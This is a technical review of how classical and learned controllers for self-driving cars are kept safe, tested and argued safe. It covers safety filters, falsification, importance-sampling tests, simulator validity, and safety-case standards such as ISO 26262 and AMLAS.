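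They then used the verifier NCubeV to search the new network for violations of the rule. In 3.6 hours, it found 14,917 input regions that contained violations. The team simulated one case from each region. With the simulator's normal traffic, 538 of these cases ended in a crash, and braking could have prevented all of them. When the car ahead made an emergency stop, 3,593 cases ended in a crash. The simulator's normal traffic rarely braked hard, so the network had had little chance to learn how to respond.

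Prebet and colleagues then put a filter around this network. They ran the filtered network 1,000 times behind a car that braked hard, always starting from a state in which the follower could still stop.

| Controller | Runs with a crash | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 99.6% | 5.44 |
| Network with a switch to braking | 0% | 16.47 |
| Network with a shield | 0% | 16.47 |

For this task, a classical layer can make a bad policy safe. The network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, and a formula that takes almost no time to evaluate prevented all of those crashes. The filter also raised the reward, because a car earns no further reward after it crashes. The shield selected the idle action in 6.3% of steps and the switch never did, but this did not affect the average reward.

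Even here, the team had to widen the speed range it checked, because the simulator occasionally produced speeds slightly outside the model's limits, which would have turned the shield off. The team had already dropped most of the check on whether the world matches the model, because the simulator differed from the model so often that the shield would have been inactive in most states.

The team also tried to train a better network. They made other cars brake hard at random during training and reduced the network to two layers of 16 units. It drove 1,000 test runs behind a braking car without a crash. The verifier still found 11,059 regions with a violation, and simulations started from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car. In 181 of the normal-traffic crashes and 40 of the others, the controlled car crashed even though it braked fully, which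 the proof rules out. The simulator's coarse time steps caused these crashes. They disappeared with finer steps, but most of the remaining crashes did not.

### Changing lanes

In a single lane, the backup controller only has to brake or accelerate. *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to lane changes in dense traffic with a design called Simplex-Drive. A policy trained by deep reinforcement learning normally drives. The backup controller picks a velocity outside all velocity obstacles, which are the sets of velocities that would lead to a collision with another road user. A verified switching unit decides which of the two controls the car.

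Chen and colleagues proved the design correct and tested it in simulation, where the car stayed safe even when the policy alone would have left the safe states. They report no loss of control performance. The basic velocity-obstacle method assumes that other vehicles keep their current velocity, so a guarantee of this kind must include an assumption about how quickly they can brake or swerve.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) adds a second backup controller for when other drivers break the assumptions of the first. In one simulated run, the car had to cross traffic and pull over. The first backup's plan assumed that no other car would brake suddenly, but one did. The second backup, which only avoids collisions, kept the car safe by taking over and braking in the lane. It returned control 3.5 s into the run, once the other car had finished braking,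 so the car did not have to give up its original goal.

### Letting the policy tune a classical controller

Engineers can also keep the classical controller and use a learned policy only to adjust a few of its settings. In *Learning to Tune Pure Pursuit in Autonomous Racing*, Elgouhary and El-Wakeel (2026) used pure pursuit to compute every steering command for a small racing car and trained a network with PPO to adjust two settings. The network sets the lookahead distance, between 0.35 and 4 m, and a gain between 0.45 and 1.15 that multiplies the steering. In simulation, its inputs are the car's speed and the curvature of the racing line at three points.

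They trained the policy on one circuit and tested it on two others. For each controller, they raised or lowered the speed of the planned racing line until they found the fastest version at which the car finished ten laps out of ten. On the Montreal circuit the results were:

| Controller | Change to planned speed | Average lap |
|---|---|---|
| Learned lookahead and gain | +16% | 32.85 s |
| Learned lookahead only | +13% | 33.23 s |
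| Lookahead proportional to speed, within limits | +10% | 34.25 s |
| Fixed lookahead | −10% | 41.35 s |
| MPC | −15% | 48.06 s |

The learned policy was 1.4 s a lap, or about 4%, faster than a simple linear rule, which was 7.1 s faster than a fixed lookahead. Most of the benefit therefore came from adapting the lookahead at all, which an engineer can do with one line of code. On a real one-tenth-scale car, with every controller following the same planned speeds, laps averaged 9.46 s for the policy and 9.72 s for the linear rule, and each varied by about a quarter of a second from lap to lap. MPC took 15.42 s, but this version was probably poorly set up, since MPC kept up with a learned policy in Czechmanowski and colleagues' tests.

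Pure pursuit is stable at every fixed lookahead, but that does not make the tuned controller stable. The equation for the sideways offset is enough to show this for a car with no delay and a gain of 1 that starts 5 cm to one side of a straight path and parallel to it, with the lookahead alternating between the two ends of the learned range.

With a lookahead of 0.35 m, the car turns sharply towards the path. After 27 cm, it is 3.2 cm away and points towards the path at 5.3 degrees. The lookahead then jumps to 4 m. The car straightens only gently, so it crosses the path and is 9.9 cm off on the other side when it is parallel again 3.5 m later. The lookahead drops back to 0.35 m and the pattern repeats. The offset doubles about every 3.8 m, even though the car would return to the path with either setting alone.

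This pattern is contrived. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel also smooth the settings, so that each moves only a fifth of the way to its new value in one step, which makes such jumps less likely at racing speeds. But they don't prove that the whole system is safe. If the policy's outputs stop arriving, the car falls back on the linear rule. Nearly 19,500 steps of testing never triggered this fallback, and it would not react to bad outputs that arrive on time.

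An engineer could rule out the growing swings by finding one Lyapunov function that decreases at every permitted setting, or by limiting how fast the settings may change. The engineer could also impose a minimum dwell time, which holds each setting long enough for the offset to shrink. The delay must also stay within its limit throughout. At 6 m/s with a lookahead of 0.35 m, that limit is only about 0.03 s.

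### Letting the policy guide an optimiser

*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2023) uses a learned policy to address a different weakness of MPC. Fast MPC programs simplify their problem around the previous plan and look for improvements nearby. If the previous plan stays behind a slow lorry, the program may never find a plan that overtakes it. In SRMPC, the policy proposes a complete trajectory at each step, and MPC improves that trajectory instead of the previous plan.

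They ran each method 1,000 times on a simulated three-lane highway and counted the runs that ended in a collision or with the car leaving the road:

| Traffic | Learned policy | MPC | MPC guided by the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 30.8% | 62.5% | 21.5% |
| Dense | 54.0% | 78.8% | 35.3% |

The combination did better than either part, but it still failed in more than a fifth of runs in light traffic. Giving the classical optimiser final control over every command did not make the car safe. Fischer and colleagues had softened the collision constraints so that a plan always existed, which allowed the solver to return plans that violated those constraints with a penalty. A safety filter with a guarantee has to keep such constraints hard and have a proven backup for when it finds no plan.

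### Two stacks in production cars

Some manufacturers now run a learned and a classical driving system side by side. NVIDIA describes its DRIVE AV software, which debuts in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, as an end-to-end AI system that does the main driving, with a parallel classical safety stack that adds redundancy and guardrails. In the CLA, this is a driver-assistance system, so a human driver must supervise it. For robotaxis, NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes pairing its Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks.

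In September 2026, NVIDIA product director Matt Cragun described how the two stacks work together, according to Nikkei Business's report on the *E2E Autonomous Driving Summit* (2026). The classical stack and the learned "reasoning" stack each produce a trajectory, and an arbitration layer evaluates both and selects one in real time. The largest Alpamayo model has 34 billion parameters, which NVIDIA compresses to about 2 billion for use in a car. Even the compressed model is more than ten times the size of the largest network in the 2025 verification competition, so a filter or a fallback is a much more realistic route to a guarantee than verifying the model. At the same event, Yuji Fujita of PwC Consulting said that combining rules for safety limits with end-to-end AI had become the mainstream approach.

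The arrangement resembles Simplex, but a Simplex proof needs a precise switching condition and a backup that is safe from every state in which it might take over. NVIDIA's announcement and safety page give neither, and they don't report how often the classical stack takes control. TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026) quotes Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, as saying that when the system is not very confident about a situation, "we go back to a simpler, safer guardrail system". Confidence is a weaker basis for switching than stopping distance, because a model can be confident and wrong, and by the time its confidence drops, the classical stack may have too little room to stop.

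### Where a filter can fail

A filter depends on what the car perceives. If the measured gap can be wrong by up to 2 m, the braking rule needs 38 m instead of 36. An engineer can add that margin easily, but no margin helps if the software fails to detect the lorry. In Ivanov and colleagues' corridor, the lidar registered open space where there was a wall. A filter that used the same lidar would have let through the commands that drove the car into the wall.

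The natural remedy is to give the filter separate sensing. NVIDIA says that its classical stack provides redundancy in sensing as well as in planning and execution. Redundancy helps less the more often the two systems fail at the same time. Two programs that use the same camera can both miss a pedestrian in low sun, while a radar may still detect the pedestrian.

Frequent intervention can also slow a vehicle. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a wheeled robot followed one path without switching at an average of 0.54 m/s, almost as fast as with the learned controller alone. On a square path, the monitor had to switch to the backup controller. The proof then required a dwell time of 12.45 s, so the robot stayed in its slower mode for some time after the danger had passed. The paper attributes part of the lost speed to the monitor letting the learned controller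 drive in a smaller region than it could.

A filter can also keep a car safe while preventing it from completing its trip. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most runtime filters check for collisions and whether the next manoeuvre is possible, but not whether the car can still complete its trip, for example by reaching its checkpoints within the remaining budget.

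Training a policy with the filter switched on creates a subtler problem. If the policy outputs a command to accelerate towards the lorry, the filter brakes, the car stops, and the policy receives the same reward as if it had braked itself. The reward therefore gives it no incentive to learn to brake. If someone later loosens the filter or a fault disables it, the policy may be far more dangerous than engineers would expect from its record.

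Engineers can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter corrects a command. The *Neural Simplex Architecture* paper reports that keeping unsafe commands in the training data is useful if they carry a large enough penalty. It also helps to test the policy in simulation with the filter off. The highway network never crashed with its filter on but crashed in nearly every run without it, so its safety depended almost entirely on the filter. In such a case, the filter's reliability matters as much as that of the brakes.

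Stopping can also be dangerous. *REDriver Runtime Enforcement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) criticises existing enforcement methods for relying on blunt measures such as emergency braking. In the highway study, Prebet and colleagues proved separately that a car escapes danger from a vehicle ahead by braking and from a vehicle behind by accelerating. Neither proof covers a car with vehicles close ahead and close behind, which may need to do both at once. The filter would have to keep the car out of that position by leaving a larger gap ahead, so that it can brake gently enough for the driver behind to react.

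## How much can testing show, and does the answer depend on the controller?

Proofs and filters cover only what their models include, so engineers also test the car. Road tests can expose failures that nobody thought to model, but they cover only the situations that come up, and a good driver rarely meets dangerous ones.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose that a controller fails in each run with probability p, and that the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on p is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

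(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is

p ≈ 3/n

After thirty simulation runs without a failure, like those of the learned policy in Sabaa and Emam's comparison, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. A thousand such runs lower that limit to 0.3%. Prebet and colleagues' retrained highway network completed a thousand runs behind a braking car without a failure, but a verifier still found thousands of regions of starting states from which it crashed. Both results can be true because the 0.3% limit applies only to starting states like those in the thousand runs, while the verifier searched every state in a range.

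Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* applies the same formula to road deaths. In 2013, the US traffic death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths expected over that distance, or 400 years for the same fleet.

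Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so just under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches the human injury rate. Engineers could also accept less confidence. According to Kalra and Paddock, the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for components, which would cut the required distance for deaths from 275 million miles to 64 million. But a car exactly as deadly as the average driver would then pass the test half the time.

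### What the formula assumes

The runs have to be independent and drawn from the conditions in which the car will drive. Thirty laps of one track on one afternoon are not independent, because they share the same tarmac, light and tyres. If a fault appears only on wet roads, a million miles on dry roads provide no evidence about it.

The system also has to stay the same during the test. The hundred-car fleet covers about 1.8 million miles a month. If its operator installs a retrained network every month and counts only that network's miles, the upper limit on the death rate never falls below about 160 per 100 million miles, 150 times the human rate. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) notes that a changed vehicle may need a completely new round of testing.

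Developers can reuse some of the old evidence by replaying recorded drives through the new network and comparing its commands with the old network's. But once the commands differ, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next, because the car would have taken a different path.

Changing a classical controller creates a new system too, but an engineer can often calculate the effect. If pure pursuit's lookahead distance increases from 20 to 22 m, the delay it tolerates at 20 m/s rises from 0.52 to 0.57 s. Retraining can change every weight in a network. In Ivanov and colleagues' corridor study, repeating the same training changed whether a network could pass verification.

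### Choosing the tests

Most miles are uneventful, so testers can learn more per mile by creating the situations that matter. In scenario-based testing, they repeat one kind of event many times, such as another car cutting in at close range. Suppose such a cut-in happens once every 1,000 miles, so a car would have to drive about 3 million miles to meet 3,000 of them. If the car instead passes 3,000 cut-in tests, its chance of crashing in a cut-in is below about one in a thousand, which means less than one such crash per million miles.

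This calculation requires the frequency of cut-ins, and it does not account for events missing from the testers' list. Feng, Yan and colleagues add that existing scenario methods handle only a few vehicles for a few seconds. They also report that 91.5% of fatal injuries in US crashes in 2018 involved only one or two vehicles, which makes this limitation less serious.

Falsification goes further and searches for a failure. Song, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, describe the standard method. Testers write the safety requirement in a formal language called signal temporal logic, which turns each simulated run into a robustness score. If a cruise controller must keep a safe distance throughout a 50 s run, the score is

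ρ = the smallest value of (gap − safe distance) during the run

The car passes if the score is positive and fails if it is negative. If one pattern of braking by the car ahead gives a score of 12 m and another gives 4 m, the search program tries more patterns like the second. It stops when a score falls below zero or it reaches its limit on simulations. If the results were only "pass" or "fail", they would not show that the second pattern came closer to a failure.

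The runs in a search are not a random sample of traffic, so a search that finds no crash does not support the 3/n limit, and one that finds a crash does not show how often that crash would happen.

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for crashes. An adversary controls the surroundings and earns a reward when the car under test crashes. Many versions also reward it for finding likely crashes over far-fetched ones. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a network to cause crashes by controlling the eight cars closest to the one under test. The network received 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise.

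Ordinary training made no progress, because almost no moment of highway driving affects whether a crash happens. Feng, Sun and colleagues then trained the network only on moments when a crash might soon follow, a method they call dense reinforcement learning. This removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes. In one crash, three cars closed in on the test car from different sides.

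### From a staged crash to a crash rate

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the tests and then corrects for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability of a drive x in normal traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. Testers multiply each crash by the weight

W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

and divide the total by the number of drives. Suppose that a hard cut-in happens in one drive in 100,000 and that the car crashes in a tenth of them. If it never crashes otherwise, its true rate is one crash per million drives. To estimate this rate to within 30% at 90% confidence, testers would have to see about 30 crashes, which takes 30 million ordinary drives.

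If the simulator instead stages a hard cut-in in half of all drives, the car meets about 500 cut-ins in 1,000 drives and crashes about 50 times. Each crash has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.00002/1,000, or one in a million. About 570 of these drives give the same precision as 30 million ordinary ones.

The estimate is right on average only if every crash that can happen in normal traffic can also happen in the test. Even then, one rare crash with a heavy weight can change the estimate a lot. If the car crashed once in the 500 drives without a cut-in, that crash would have a weight of about 2, and the estimate would jump to one in 500.

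In real traffic, the weight of a drive is the product of one factor for each manoeuvre the testers altered, so the weights vary wildly when many manoeuvres are altered. Feng, Yan and colleagues limited this variation by altering less than 2% of the manoeuvres near the test car. Feng, Sun and colleagues used dense reinforcement learning to decide when a nearby car should do something dangerous, and with what probability. The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

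| Test | In ordinary traffic | With the trained adversary | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

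For the last two rows, a real Lincoln drove around an otherwise empty track while its software received the positions of simulated cars. This makes it safe to test near-collisions with the car's real steering and brakes.

The method does speed up testing, but it measures the crash rate in Feng, Sun and colleagues' model of traffic. They varied the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles, but not the weather, and the driving data behind the 2021 study came from dry highways in daylight. The method can also make a controller look safer than it is. When they trained the adversary on data from its own current behaviour instead of a fixed one, the test underestimated the crash rate.

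### What a passed test says about nearby cases

For pure pursuit on a straight road, the car is in theory stable up to a single maximum delay, which depends on speed and lookahead distance. If it is stable with a delay of 0.5 s, it should also be stable with any shorter delay at the same speed and lookahead distance, so one test near the limit provides evidence for all shorter delays. A network trained with a delay of 0.5 s might drive worse with 0.3 s, so testers would have to test the shorter delay separately.

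A learned policy also has many more combinations to search. Ten values each of speed, lookahead distance and delay make 1,000 combinations. Sabaa and Emam's policy has 14 inputs, and ten values of each make 100 trillion. Many of these could never occur on a road, but nobody has listed which ones. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) notes that finding a failure is often hardest when the network is well trained, since each attempt requires another simulation. Its method saves time by reusing parts of earlier simulations, and outperformed the alternatives on a simulated car that avoids obstacles.

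However, not every classical controller behaves smoothly. In Lin, McPhee and Azad's cruise-control tests, MPC's cost jumped when its horizon was 0.1 seconds shorter. An MPC solver can also switch from passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right after a tiny change in the car's position. MPC therefore has only part of the testing advantage that controllers with a simple formula have.

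### The same tests on both kinds

Few studies have run the same test generator on both classical and learned controllers. Song, Lyu and colleagues did so for three driving tasks, and they knew of no earlier public benchmark of this kind. They ran each of four search algorithms 30 times on every controller, with up to 300 simulations per search. The table shows how many of the 120 searches per controller found a violation of the safety requirement. SAC and A2C are two more reinforcement learning methods.

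| Task | MPC | Learned policies |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 21 | DDPG 2, SAC 11, TD3 41 |
| Lane keeping | 111 | DDPG 0, PPO 117, SAC 118, A2C 119 |
| Parking | 0 | DDPG 120, TD3 120 |

Whether a controller was classical or learned did not predict the result. MPC was the safest at parking and among the worst at lane keeping, where the learned policies ranged from no violations to a violation in nearly every search. Testing only the DDPG policy would have given quite the wrong impression of the others.

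The lane-keeping results also show how little random testing can reveal. Song, Lyu and colleagues chose controllers that had passed 100 random simulations, which supports an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate. One search algorithm then found violations after an average of about 5 simulations for the A2C policy, 7 for the PPO policy and 31 for MPC. The same algorithm found no violations by any of the cruise controllers, but another found violations by one of them, the TD3 policy, in 25 of 30 searches, so one algorithm's failure to find a violation is weak evidence that a controller is safe.

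Song, Lyu and colleagues conclude that existing falsification tools are not effective enough for learned controllers. Their driving results give little support to this conclusion, since the tools found violations in most of the learned policies and, in lane keeping, usually found them faster than for MPC. The tools found no violations in the DDPG lane keeper, but only a verifier could show whether it had any.

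Feng, Yan and colleagues' study is the other direct comparison. They tested a driver that follows two standard traffic formulas and one trained by deep reinforcement learning, in simulated highway traffic:

| | Rule-based driver | Learned driver |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per crash | 513,000 | 1,540,000 |
| Tests needed in ordinary traffic | 43.9 million | 141 million |
| Tests needed with staged manoeuvres | 87,400 | 23,200 |
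| Speed-up | about 500 | about 6,000 |

The learned driver followed other cars more closely but crashed a third as often. For comparison, the paper gives 479,000 miles per crash for human drivers on US highways. The test generator identified which manoeuvres would be dangerous by predicting the car's reactions with the same two formulas that the rule-based driver uses. The speed-up was larger for the learned driver, even though one might expect this method to work badly on a network. The exact speed-up is uncertain because the average over ten repeats ranged from 2,270 to 9,400 tests, depending on one setting of the generator.

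Both drivers choose accelerations and lane changes, and a traffic simulator works out the steering, so the study compares decisions in traffic, not steering laws. It still suggests that testers can use the same generator for both kinds of controller without knowing how the controller works inside.

### Can a simulator stand in for the road?

All of these methods rely heavily on simulation, so someone has to show that the simulator is good enough. In November 2026, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 34506, the first international standard for judging this, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. The standard covers how well the simulator performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it.

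Checking how testers use a simulator is sensible because the same program can be accurate for one purpose and useless for another. A simulator that uses the kinematic bicycle model may be fine for parking but badly wrong for an emergency lane change. The standard helps people decide whether to believe a simulated result, but a believable result can still show that the car drives badly. Daniel Quirke of the driving-software company Wayve welcomed the standard and said he hoped it would develop to cover the latest simulation methods.

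Simulator errors matter more for a learned policy trained in the same simulator than for a classical controller. An engineer who tunes pure pursuit in simulation adjusts only one or two numbers, so there is little room to fit the simulator's errors. Training adjusts thousands of weights to maximize reward in the simulator, so the policy can come to depend on those errors. More test runs in that simulator won't reveal the problem, because they contain the same errors.

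### A billion kilometres of self-play

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, describes a driving policy trained over 1.6 billion km in a simulator called Gigaflow. The policy is a network of six million parameters, and training took under ten days on a single computer with eight graphics processors. It learned through self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the road users, so the traffic improves along with the policy. Each simulated world held up to 150 copies, with different settings that made some drive cautiously and others run red lights.

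In a long test afterwards, the policy drove more than 3 million km between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. For reference, the paper gives 829,000 km per police-reported crash for US drivers. But the team had made the test easier than training by reducing the random disturbances, letting the policy issue commands more often, and setting every road user to put safety first. The other cars were also copies of the policy, as they had been in training.

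The policy did worse in traffic that other people had programmed. On the Waymax benchmark, which uses scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 187 and judged five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. Each scenario covers less than 100 m, so that is at least one such collision per 880 km. The scenarios include many more merges and difficult turns than ordinary driving does, so this figure overstates the risk, while the figure of 3 million km understates it. The two figures differ by a factor of more than 3,000, which shows how much a simulated crash rate depends on the test conditions.

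At Gigaflow's training speed, simulating Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would take about 61 hours and cost less than $2,300. With distance this cheap, what simulated testing can show depends mainly on whether the simulated cars, pedestrians and sensors behave like real ones. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* makes no claim about physical cars and largely leaves out perception. *Pictura* (2026) points out that the agents in such simulators act on information that hardly any on-board sensors could supply, and *TerraZero* (2026) notes that Gigaflow trained entirely on synthetic maps. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) warns that pure self-play can produce driving conventions that work among copies of the same policy but are incompatible with people.

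Testing in a second simulator can reveal weaknesses, as an attempt to repeat the Gigaflow work shows. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained smaller networks in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the networks in a real car. They then tested the networks in CARLA, a more detailed simulator. The networks scored between 17 and 30 out of 100 on three sets of routes where the Gigaflow policy had scored 92 to 99.

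Some of the failures came from a loophole in the training simulator, which penalised a car for crossing the stop line at a red light but drew that line across only the lane entering the junction. One network learned to swerve into the oncoming lane and drive around the line. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the team inspected. A test in the training simulator, with the same definition of a violation, would have recorded none of these detours as violations. An MPC with the same line as its only constraint could take the same detour, although an engineer could see it in the MPC's plan.

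Most of the other red-light violations came from a difference in the rules, because CARLA also counts a violation if the light changes after the car has crossed the line but before it has fully entered the junction. Testers who rely on automatic counts therefore have to check how a violation is defined.

Steering caused a more basic problem. Cars in CARLA respond to steering commands in a more complicated way than cars in the training simulator. The networks made no meaningful progress in CARLA until Sisask and colleagues varied the strength of the steering and acceleration by up to 10% either way during training. A network trained without this variation could have passed every test in its own simulator and been unable to follow a road in another.

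For pure pursuit, an engineer can calculate the effect of such an error. On a straight road and without delay, steering that is 10% too weak lowers the damping ratio from 0.71 to 0.67, and steering that is 10% too strong raises it to 0.74. In both cases, the car returns to its path almost as it would without the error.

### What a fleet's crash record shows

Testing on public roads avoids the problem of an unrealistic simulator. Kalra and Paddock report that Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries and none a death. Applying the 3/n limit to deaths gives an upper bound of 230 per 100 million miles, about 210 times the human rate, so the absence of deaths was very little evidence that the fleet was safe.

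Even the crash count was too small for a firm comparison with human drivers. Only four of the 11 crashes were serious enough to require a report to the authorities. Four crashes in 1.3 million miles are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 80 to 790 per 100 million miles. That range includes the human rate of 190 reported crashes, or an estimated 382 when unreported ones are counted. Trained operators also sat behind the wheel and could step in, so the record reflects the combined performance of software and operator.

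Driverless fleets have since driven far enough to compare injury crashes, but deaths are so rare that comparing them takes hundreds of millions of miles. Developers sometimes use disengagements, in which the software hands over control or a test driver takes it, because they happen more often. Feng, Sun and colleagues compare a 2021 rate of one disengagement per 50,000 miles with one crash per 530,000 miles for human drivers, though they acknowledge that critics consider disengagements a biased measure. The two rates count different events, since many disengagements would not have ended in a crash.

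A fleet's record, whatever its size, reflects the combined effect of the sensors, the prediction of other road users, the planner, the controller, the choice of streets and the behaviour of everyone else on them. If a fleet crashes less often than human drivers, its controller is at least good enough for the paths its planner chose. The record doesn't show whether a different controller would have done better, or whether this one would work with a planner that plans sharper turns.

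Engineers can learn more about the controller from the cars' logs. A car that records its distance from the planned path ten times a second produces 36,000 measurements an hour, and large deviations show up long before one causes a crash. Consecutive measurements are far from independent, so an hour of them provides much less information than 36,000 separate tests. But they isolate the controller's performance from the rest of the driving system's, which a crash count cannot do.

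## How does the written safety argument differ for the two kinds of controller?

Before a car goes on the road, engineers have to combine the proofs and test results into a safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as evidence together with a clear argument for a claim about a system's safety in a particular operating context.

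### Claims, argument and evidence

A claim such as "the car stays in its lane" is too broad to test directly, so engineers split it into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence. The argument explains why the smaller claims together support the larger one. For example, engineers could support the claim that a pure pursuit loop is stable by calculating that the loop tolerates a delay of 0.52 s and using timing measurements to support the claim that the delay never exceeds 0.3 s.

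Many engineers draw this structure as a diagram in goal structuring notation, which has separate symbols for claims, strategies, assumptions, context and evidence. Writing the assumptions down lets reviewers challenge them. *Assurance 2.0*, a newer approach, includes these challenges in the document. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies it to an end-to-end car and calls the challenges defeaters. A defeater for the timing claim might be that the team measured on a cool day, and that the computer slows down when it is hot. The team then has to answer it, perhaps by repeating the measurements in a heated chamber.

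### Which standard covers what

ISO 26262 deals with faults in a car's electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it. Together, the ratings set an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). A lane keeper that steers into the next lane at motorway speed with no driver watching gets the worst rating on all three scales, so it is assigned level D.

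ISO 21448 covers "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken, because a specification is incomplete or a component doesn't perform well enough. Coulter's program with two different lookahead distances had a fault, so it falls under ISO 26262. The corridor car that drove into walls because its lidar misread shiny surfaces falls under ISO 21448. So does a correctly programmed pure pursuit controller that commands a turn too sharp for the tyres, so classical controllers need both standards too.

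ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for AI components. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) points out that the specification defines an AI model as something that makes inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge". A learned policy fits that definition, but pure pursuit and an MPC with a hand-written model do not. An MPC that predicts with a learned vehicle model, like the one Ali and colleagues tested, would count as AI.

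UL 4600 covers the safety case for a whole vehicle that operates without human supervision, while AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers the safety case for one learned component. The six stages of AMLAS are scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides an argument template for each stage, which a team fills in with its own evidence.

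| Document | Subject | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults | Second, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a fault | First, 2022 |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Third, 2023 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | First, 2024 |
| AMLAS | Safety cases for learned components | Version 1, 2021; journal version, 2025 |

All three ISO documents are due to change. A new edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* was still a working draft in March 2026. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the new edition would be published in 2027 at the earliest and would include updates for AI. ISO registered a revision of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* in October 2025 and lists *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) as "to be revised".

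A team can use several of these documents in one safety case. The template in *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) starts with the claim that the car's crash rate within its ODD stays below a set limit. It uses ISO 21448 for the vehicle and its systems, and ISO/PAS 8800 for the AI component. But Nolte and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 8800 takes the system-level requirements as given, and that engineers still lack good methods for turning a limit on crashes into a limit on a network's errors.

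### Two safety cases for keeping a lane

Suppose a car has to keep its lane on a motorway with no driver watching. The ODD allows speeds up to 30 m/s (108 km/h), bends of at least 1,000 m radius and a friction coefficient of at least 0.4, which rules out ice. The car and lane widths are the same as before, which leaves 93 cm on each side. The top claim in both safety cases is that the whole car stays inside its lane anywhere in this ODD.

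One design uses pure pursuit with a lookahead of 30 m. Its safety case needs a stability claim, for which the delay limit at 30 m/s is again 0.52 s, and an error budget. The budget adds up the steady errors:

- If the car understeers as much as Murphy's HMMWV did, it settles 21 cm outside the path on the tightest bend.
- A heading error of half a degree adds 26 cm.
- An error of 15 cm in the estimated position adds another 15 cm.

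That leaves 31 cm for gusts, ruts and sloping roads. An MPC version would treat the lane edges as constraints and reserve room in its tube for these disturbances.

The other design is a learned policy with two layers of 256 units, trained in simulation with PPO. The table compares the two safety cases branch by branch, with a judgement of how strong the evidence can be.

| Branch | Pure pursuit or MPC | Learned policy |
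|---|---|---|
| Requirement in the design | Error budget or constraint: strong | Reward and training scenarios: weak |
| Correctness of the design | Proof on paper: strong within its model | Computer proof: strong if it succeeds |
| Correctness of the code | Strong for pure pursuit, moderate for an MPC solver | Strong for the network's code, moderate for the training code |
| Validity of the vehicle model | Comparison with recorded drives: moderate | The same comparison: weaker, because training can exploit errors |
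| Coverage of the ODD | Calculation for the worst case: strong for listed conditions | Proofs over ranges, or tests: moderate to weak |
| Behaviour outside the ODD | Predictable but not safe: weak | Hard to predict: very weak |
| Response to faults | Calculated margins and fault tests: strong | Fault tests: moderate |
| Effect of a change | Recalculation and a few tests: strong | New proofs and tests: depends on how many the team repeats |

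### From the requirement to the code

In the pure pursuit design, a reviewer can trace the 93 cm from the requirement to the budget and then to the lookahead distance. In MPC, the 93 cm appears directly as a constraint in the optimisation problem, but the reviewer still has to check that nobody has softened it.

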